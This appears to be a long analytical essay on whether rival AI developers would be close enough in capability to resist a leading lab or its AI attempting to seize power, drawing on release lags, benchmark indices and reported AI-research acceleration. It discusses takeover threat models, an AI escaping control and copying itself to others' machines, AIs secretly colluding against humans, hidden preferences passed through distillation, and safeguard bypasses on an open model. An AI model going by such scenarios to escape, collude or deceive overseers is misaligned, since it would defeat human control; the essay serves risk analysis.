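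A government can also make a released model unavailable. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, soon after launch, following a US government directive. Anthropic still had Fable 5, and the model kept its first place on Epoch's index. A model's place on an index of released models therefore doesn't show whether anyone besides its developer can use it.

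### How delays change the lag

A delay before release lengthens the true lag only if the leader waits longer than the follower. Suppose the leader finishes a model on date $d_L$ and holds it for a time $h_L$, and the follower finishes an equally good model on date $d_F$ and holds it for $h_F$. The published lag is the difference between the release dates:

$$\text{published lag} = (d_F + h_F) - (d_L + h_L).$$

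The true lag is the difference between the dates on which they finished:

$$d_F - d_L = \text{published lag} + h_L - h_F.$$

If the published lag is four months, and the leader holds its models for four months before release while the follower holds its models for two weeks, the true lag is seven and a half months. If both wait four months, the true lag is the same as the published one.

By Epoch's scores, Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to match o3. It came out in January 2026, 286 days after OpenAI released o3 and 403 days after OpenAI announced it. Moonshot also had Kimi K2.5 for some time before releasing it, which offsets some of the extra 117 days, but probably not all of them. Open-weight developers have less to gain from waiting, since they depend on new models to win attention and customers.

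A government or security company that relies on public models trails the leader's best internal system by at least the leader's release delay, even if rivals have equally capable unreleased models. At 14 ECI points a year, a 117-day delay amounts to about 4.5 points, almost as much as Fable 5.2's margin over GPT-6 Astra. Faster progress would widen that gap for the same delay, and Linford reported that evaluators already think Anthropic's pace has doubled.

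The two delays seem to largely cancel out between the leading companies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. GPT-6.2 Astra followed Fable 5.2 within about a week. Training a model takes months, so OpenAI must have had both models finished, or nearly finished, when Anthropic released its own. Fable 5.2's five-point lead during that week is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead Anthropic was in private.

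The private gap may still be large at times. Competition for customers encourages companies to release ordinary improvements quickly, but they have a reason to delay releasing a model with an especially dangerous skill. Public lags are therefore least informative about the abilities that would matter most in a takeover attempt. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep a model private if it speeds up their own research.

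Anthropic has a private version of the ECI that adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page that summarizes information about Epoch from Anthropic's documents. The two versions have few results in common, so a score on the private version can't be placed directly on the public scale. Outsiders who learned an internal model's score would still have trouble saying how many months ahead the model was.

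### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented example of a company holding back a dangerous model is Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Epoch AI and the evaluator METR had tested it before then. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Fasano and colleagues report that these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and describe the purpose as a head start over malicious users.

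OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI saw both models as large jumps in hacking ability, though Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41% in CAISI's runs of ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 was already complete, or close to it, when Anthropic made its announcement, and Epoch recorded testing a pre-release version. The two companies had evidently been making similar progress at the same time, with Anthropic further along in hacking.

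On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 replaced GPT-5.5 Pro at the top of the ECI. Epoch's September scores don't include Mythos Preview, so the public index shows OpenAI leading throughout April and May. If Mythos Preview was about as capable overall as Fable 5, Anthropic had been ahead since at least 7 April, and OpenAI led only among released models for the last 63 days of its 180-day lead.

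Anthropic's lead in hacking had probably ended within another two weeks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that OpenAI had made its specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable, and that the improved model beat the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. The article also notes that, without Mythos, researchers could already find many of the same flaws. The security company Aisle claimed that its AI agents were outperforming Mythos in several tests. Anthropic's model was therefore never the only way to find flaws. According to Fasano and colleagues, it stood out because it could build complete attacks unaided.

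Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Fasano and colleagues judged the model comparable to Mythos Preview and used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Project Glasswing's head start over people without special access had lasted a little under five months.

How long Anthropic was alone depends on what a rival had to do:

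| Standard | First rival | Date | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similarly large jump in hacking ability, according to AISI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 days |
| Better results than Mythos 5 on key cyber benchmarks, according to Axios | GPT-5.5-Cyber | By 23 June | At most 77 days |
| Similar ability to build attacks, with public weights, according to Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Late August | About 20 weeks |

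The second row uses a higher standard than Mythos Preview because it compares against Mythos 5, the successor model. OpenAI may therefore have matched Mythos Preview well before 23 June. The best estimate is that Anthropic was alone at its April level of attack-building for between two and eleven weeks, plus however long it had the model before announcing it. OpenAI may have been closer during that time, because it could have had an internal model stronger than GPT-5.5.

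The organizations in Project Glasswing could also use Mythos Preview from the start, so Anthropic was not entirely alone in having it. Their access let them repair software before anyone else had a comparable model. But Anthropic could have withdrawn that access, which would have made these organizations poor substitutes for independent rivals if Anthropic, or an AI in control of its systems, had tried to seize power.

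The five-month figure also covers only the time Z.ai needed to reach the April level. Less than a week after GLM-5.3's weights came out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, while Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3. The test can't measure further progress by the leaders, but it can still show when an open-weight model reaches 100%.

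## Would near-peers exist when a leader acts?

The crowded-world argument needs near-peers at the moment a leader tries to seize power. Getting there from the measured lags takes five premises:

1. Developers are months apart, not years.
2. A lag of months means a small difference in ability.
3. Rivals can run enough copies of their AI to matter.
4. Rivals stay close even when the leader hides its work.
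5. Rivals would oppose the leader.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be only about a third. But the premises aren't really independent, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a rival with plenty of chips can compete using a slightly worse model. The argument also requires that the lead is short compared with the speed of growth and that rivals notice the attempt in time.

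### Who expects near-peers, and why

Hanson argues that a leader would have near-peers, mostly because large advances usually consist of many small ones, made in different places, and they leak to others.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be fast compared with 3% annual growth, at which output takes about 23 years to double. Christiano expects rivals to be strong because AI will have transformed their economies and armies before anyone builds an overwhelming system.

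Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examines whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It compares the gap between projects with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Rivals in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years apart. If the takeoff lasts days, one project will probably finish before the next begins. If it lasts decades, several will probably go through it at the same time, and if it lasts months or years, either could happen. The measured lags between AI models are at the short end of the historical range, but whether a leader would have near-peers also depends on how long the takeoff lasts.

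In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepts Christiano's gradual picture but still puts the chance that one project could take over, if it chose to, at 30% or more. He argues from the industrial era, when a country with a large enough technological lead could have dominated the others. If a 30-year lead would have been enough then, a lead of four months to three years would be enough in a world changing 10 to 100 times as fast. The argument is weakest on whether a leader could keep such a lead while everything around it sped up. Kokotajlo later retracted part of the argument, but the retraction does not settle that question.

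*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, assumes short leads throughout. The leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors and, when the crisis comes, about two months ahead of China. In one of the two endings, AI takes over despite these short leads.

In a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden thought it about 60% likely that a software feedback loop, in which AI speeds up its own development, would compress more than three years of progress into less than one if it occurred. At that pace, a four-month lead would be worth at least a year of progress at the old rate.

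The dispute is about how much advantage a short lag gives a leader and how long a leader can keep a secret. No side's argument depends on the lags being long.

### What a lag of months is worth

The premise that developers are months apart holds despite the objection that the shortest estimates come from public tests and released models. Even on private tests, the lags are eight to ten months, and the second company is usually much closer than that.

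It is harder to say whether a few months is a small difference. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of about 4.7 points. If progress becomes twice as fast and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 9.3 points. The table uses the ECI formula to convert these gaps into expected scores on two benchmarks, one with a gentle slope of 0.08, like WeirdML, and one with a steep slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI.

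| Follower's score | Leader's lead | Leader's score, gentle slope | Leader's score, steep slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7 points | 59% | 73% |
| 50% | 9.3 points | 68% | 88% |
| 5% | 4.7 points | 7% | 12% |
| 5% | 9.3 points | 10% | 27% |

Small differences accumulate over a long operation, so a 4.7-point lead can matter even though it looks modest on most of these rows. A follower that gets each step of a 32-step operation right 97% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake would complete the whole operation 38% of the time. With the steep slope, a leader 4.7 points ahead would complete it 69% of the time, and a leader 9.3 points ahead 87% of the time. Real agents recover from many mistakes, which narrows the difference.

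The doubled figure assumes that followers speed up too. If only the leader doubles its pace, then after a year a four-month lag becomes eight months and the score gap quadruples to almost 19 points. At their old speed, followers would need another 16 months to reach the level the leader had at that point.

### Is progress already twice as fast?

The best evidence of a doubling comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. On the team's main measure, Anthropic's private version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's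 progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. But during the assessment its chief executive called on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and METR accepts no payment for its work.

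Anthropic's public scores have also been rising faster. In Epoch AI's September data, its best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose 1.7 times as fast, by about 22 points a year, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Different start and end points would give a somewhat different ratio.

The cause is more disputed than the speed. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, objected in November 2026 that the industry as a whole had not sped up twice. OpenAI roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic did so about a year later. Anthropic may therefore have been late in getting the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, and AI help with research may have contributed little to its speed-up. METR found a smaller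 speed-up of 1.4 times when it included every developer's models, which fits this reading. But METR said the figure could instead be smaller because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a single large jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. On METR's trend, Anthropic's private index rises by about 29 points a year. A four-month lag at that rate would be almost ten points, close to the doubled figure above, although the private and public scales are not strictly comparable.

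The two readings have opposite implications for near-peers. If Anthropic was catching up on a method OpenAI already had, its acceleration is an example of a rival closing a gap. If Anthropic's own AI caused the acceleration, whoever has the best AI improves fastest, and small leads could grow.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took the second view and worked out how much help researchers must be getting. Effective compute grows at $g_C + g_M$, where $g_C$ is the growth rate of training compute and $g_M$ that of the efficiency of the developer's methods. If total growth doubles while compute grows at its old rate, efficiency must grow faster by a factor of

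$$\frac{2(g_M + g_C) - g_C}{g_M} = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_M}.$$

Cotra put this factor at about 2.5 if compute contributes half as much as better methods, and about 3 if it contributes equally. Cotra then used a range of 2 to 3 because it was uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, and doubling both doubles the rate of discovery, labor has to grow by the square of the factor, or four to nine times. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess was higher, at about ten times. Anthropic staff had informally reported about twelve.

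Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation depends heavily on giving labor and experiments equal weight. If experiments matter more, researchers need an even larger boost to produce the same doubling, which would make the AI explanation harder to believe.

A good open-weight model also helps a follower with its research. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good as Anthropic's best public model was in September 2026, when most of the period in which METR measured acceleration had passed. Moonshot can therefore use AI assistance at least roughly as good as what Anthropic's public models offered for most of that period. It still needs its own compute for experiments.

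### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A developer can measure how well the resulting base model predicts text it has never seen. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th token that actually follows, its loss over $N$ tokens is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

and lower is better. OpenAI published this loss, also called log-perplexity, for 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. In other words, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token had been rising by about 2% a year and was now rising by 17%.

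Loss falling seven times faster does not mean that models' capabilities are improving seven times faster. The ECI and METR's capability index show no matching break in trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in reply to OpenAI's, also seems to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly.

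OpenAI may also have been catching up after a delay. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the curve should flatten again after this steep part.

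This explanation would weaken the case for runaway progress, but it gives little reason to expect short lags. If it is right, the company's base models did not improve for years and then improved very quickly within months. Hanson considers lumpy advances rare, but this would be one, in an important input, even though the company's benchmark scores rose smoothly.

Faster-rising scores may also not mean broader ability. Epoch AI looked for the earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, in four measures and found it in three. The exception was a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggested that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. An attacker or defender working under constraints that developers have not trained for might therefore gain less from the recent speed-up than the ECI implies.

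The best single estimate is a doubling at Anthropic, though much of it may be catching up. A four-month lag still means a moderate difference for most work, but the difference would become large if only the leader kept accelerating.

### Enough copies to matter

A rival with a slightly worse model can partly compensate by trying more often. Under the example curves used earlier for task length, an open-weight model completes 14% of day-long tasks and the best closed model 27%. Two independent attempts by the weaker model succeed at least once

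$$1 - (1 - 0.14)^2 \approx 26\%$$

of the time, almost the same as one attempt by the stronger. A rival with twice as many copies could therefore cancel out that difference, at least on tasks where it can recognize a success and a failure does no harm.

Trailing developers usually have far fewer chips, so in practice they would make fewer attempts with a weaker model, not more.

The reply is that the leader would face the other companies and governments together. No single developer controls most of the world's AI chips, and a coalition of the others would have far more than the leader. Leaders also depend on other companies for chips. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI rents from several companies. The owner of a data center could switch it off even without a good model of its own.

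It is less clear whether a coalition could use its chips in time. Most of them are already serving customers, belong to companies that compete with one another, and run under different software. The companies would have to agree on what was happening, decide whose model to use, and give it access to systems that they normally protect from one another. An attacker would already have a single plan and chain of command. A leader could also spread copies of its AI onto other people's machines before acting, so that switching off its main data centers would no longer be enough to stop it.

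The premise therefore holds well for OpenAI and Google, and for a coalition that has prepared. It fails for most developers acting alone.

### When the leader stops sharing

Followers learn from a leader in several ways, and secrecy would not end them all at once. Distillation stops when followers lose access to the outputs of the leader's model. Imitation becomes harder when nobody announces what a new method can do. Followers can keep hiring the leader's employees for as long as those employees can leave, and theft may continue too.

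Leading companies evidently think that disclosing information helps their rivals. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that even a chart of past losses gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). But companies may overestimate how much their secrets matter, or use secrecy as an excuse to withhold awkward findings.

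Producing one model of a new kind is apparently easier than learning to improve such models as quickly as the leader does. OpenAI kept the training method for its reasoning model o1 secret, but DeepSeek released a rival in about four months. Although Anthropic had far more money and chips than DeepSeek, it took about a year to match OpenAI's faster rate of improvement, if nostalgebraist is right.

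No one has measured what happens when a leader stops sharing completely. The following calculation shows what the outcome would depend on. It assumes that a follower starts 4.7 points behind, had been improving by 14 points a year, and loses none, a quarter or half of that speed after the leader stops sharing.

| Follower's speed after the leader goes silent | Gap after six months if the leader improves by 14 points a year | Gap after six months if the leader improves by 28 points a year |
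|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 4.7 | 11.7 |
| 10.5 points a year | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| 7 points a year | 8.2 | 15.2 |

Even if the follower lost half its speed, it would fall only 3.5 points further behind over six months. The leader's acceleration widens the gap by twice as much. Secrecy works slowly because followers keep their trained models and everything they have already learned. A leader that became secretive two weeks before acting would gain almost nothing from preventing followers from distilling its models, but one that stayed secretive for two years might gain a great deal, especially if it had discovered a new kind of training.

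A company that released nothing would also lose customers to competitors, and with them the revenue that pays for its chips. It could instead keep selling a good model while using a better one privately. Epoch AI notes that leaders could limit how far others catch up through distillation by reserving their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers. Followers could then distill the public model but not the better one, and published lags would still look normal.

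Closed rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic are less vulnerable to a leader's secrecy, because they have their own researchers, data and experiments, and neither needs the other's outputs to make progress. Secrecy would mainly reduce the number of open-weight followers, who might also stop publishing their models for reasons of their own. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was shifting towards closed releases and that Meta seemed to be backing away from its commitment to open models, although Baidu had moved towards open releases after DeepSeek-R1. If the best open developers stopped publishing, the capability of the open models available to everyone else would stop rising.

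Hanson would reply that secrets this valuable rarely last, and recent events give that some support. OpenAI published its loss curve on 22 November, and Anthropic responded with its own twelve days later. Both were supporting "pacing", a proposal that developers agree on limits and wait at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If the leaders stopped at a common limit, the gaps between them would shrink, and developers outside the agreement would catch up. But a company that secretly ignored the limit would gain an unusually large lead, so the agreement would ensure that a leader had near-peers only if others could verify compliance.

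### Would rivals oppose the leader?

Suppose that another AI of nearly equal ability does exist, with enough chips. It may still not be an independent opponent.

Followers may inherit the leader's faults through distillation. In a 2025 experiment, *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a second model on them, and that model also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared when both models started from the same or a very similar base, and generally disappeared when the bases were different.

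That condition protects followers such as Moonshot, which builds its own base models, so hidden preferences of this kind probably wouldn't pass from Claude to Kimi. Ordinary preferences could, because a model trained on another's answers learns whatever attitudes those answers express. A leader's AI that knew its outputs were training a rival might also write some of them to influence that rival. DeepSeek has admitted that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so even a developer that never distills on purpose is not completely independent of other developers' models.

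Different base models can also go wrong in the same way. The leading companies use similar data, reinforcement learning and tests. If those methods tend to produce power-seeking AI, several companies could have such an AI at the same time. Each AI might then bargain with the others rather than fight for its owners. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, humans lose even though a near-peer exists, because the American and Chinese AIs pretend to design a peace treaty for their governments while agreeing on a joint successor that serves both AIs.

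This scenario is hypothetical, and such a bargain would be hard to make. Each AI would have to believe that the other could keep its promise, and each could gain by exposing the other to humans. Copies of the same model could coordinate more easily than models from different companies, so diversity among developers still provides some protection.

Rivals under firm human control may or may not resist, depending on their own interests. A company whose property and freedom are at stake has strong reason to oppose a takeover once it recognizes one. Until then, it may be more interested in selling to the leader, buying from it or overtaking it. Resistance is also risky for whoever starts it, so each rival would rather another went first. Countries facing a rising power have sometimes allied against it and sometimes joined it, and a leader could encourage rivals to join by offering some of them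 a share.

Whether others would resist a takeover depends largely on who is attempting it. If an AI has escaped its developer's control, the developer's staff, competing developers and most governments all have reason to stop it. If a few people inside a company or government are using an AI loyal to them, they can offer allies credible rewards and present the attempt as lawful. A foreign rival would probably still resist, but the government being taken over might order a domestic competitor not to.

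A rival is useful against the leader if it would lose more from the leader's victory than from a fight, even if it doesn't share humanity's values. Several of today's developers would probably meet that standard, which is lower than trustworthiness. But counting the companies near the frontier overstates the number of independent opponents, because some of them could fail together.

### If the leader had acted on 3 December 2026

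Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index on the day Raschka measured the open-weight lag, so suppose that an AI running inside Anthropic's systems tried to seize power that day without Anthropic's staff knowing. The distances below convert each lag to ECI points at 14 and 28 points a year. They are illustrations, because Raschka measured the two open-weight lags on a different index.

| Rival | Lag | Distance in ECI points | What it could do | What it could not do |
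|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About a week | 0.3 to 0.5 | Run very many copies of an equally good model to find intrusions and repair software | Shut down copies on chips it doesn't control |
| Google | Probably weeks | About 1 to 2 | Do the same with a slightly weaker model, and cut off the computing power it supplies to Anthropic | Count on matching the leader at the hardest tasks |
| Moonshot, and anyone running Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 3.6 to 7.1 | Defend its own systems without permission from any American company | Run enough copies to protect many others |
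| Amazon | 177 days | 6.8 to 13.6 | Switch off the data centers it rents to Anthropic | Match the leader's skill with its own model |

Z.ai would belong near the bottom. The method that put GLM-5.3's cyber lag at six to seven months in October puts it at a little over seven months by 3 December, measured from GPT-5.5's release. GLM-5.3 could still build working attacks, which might help disable the leader's machines, but the leader could have spent those months fixing the flaws that GLM-5.3 can find.

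The list contains one clear near-peer in both quality and quantity, and probably a second. A capability ranking can be a poor measure of power to resist. Amazon's model is the furthest behind in the table, but Amazon may be able to do more than Moonshot just by turning off machines, though only if it acts before the AI has copied itself elsewhere.

These distances all compare public models, but the leader would presumably use its best internal model, and so would OpenAI. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's chart includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, and METR's data on Anthropic included unreleased models. If Anthropic's best internal model were two months ahead of Fable 5.2 at the doubled pace, any rival without an unreleased model of its own would be about 4.7 points further behind. Moonshot would then be almost 12 points behind instead of seven, while OpenAI might still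 be level.

OpenAI would also have to trust its own AI when it needed that AI most. If Anthropic's AI had turned against its developer because of something common to both companies' training, OpenAI's staff could not assume that their own AI was reliable. They might have to fall back on an older model they understood better, and using one from June would put them about six months behind.

Now suppose the leader waits until December 2027, hiding its best models and improving by 28 points a year. If OpenAI also improves by 28 points a year, it remains about a week behind. If it improves by only 14, it ends the year 14.5 points behind, at a level the leader passed more than six months earlier. OpenAI's loss curve suggests that the company is accelerating too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule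 in *AI 2027*, so a leader may need less than the year assumed here.
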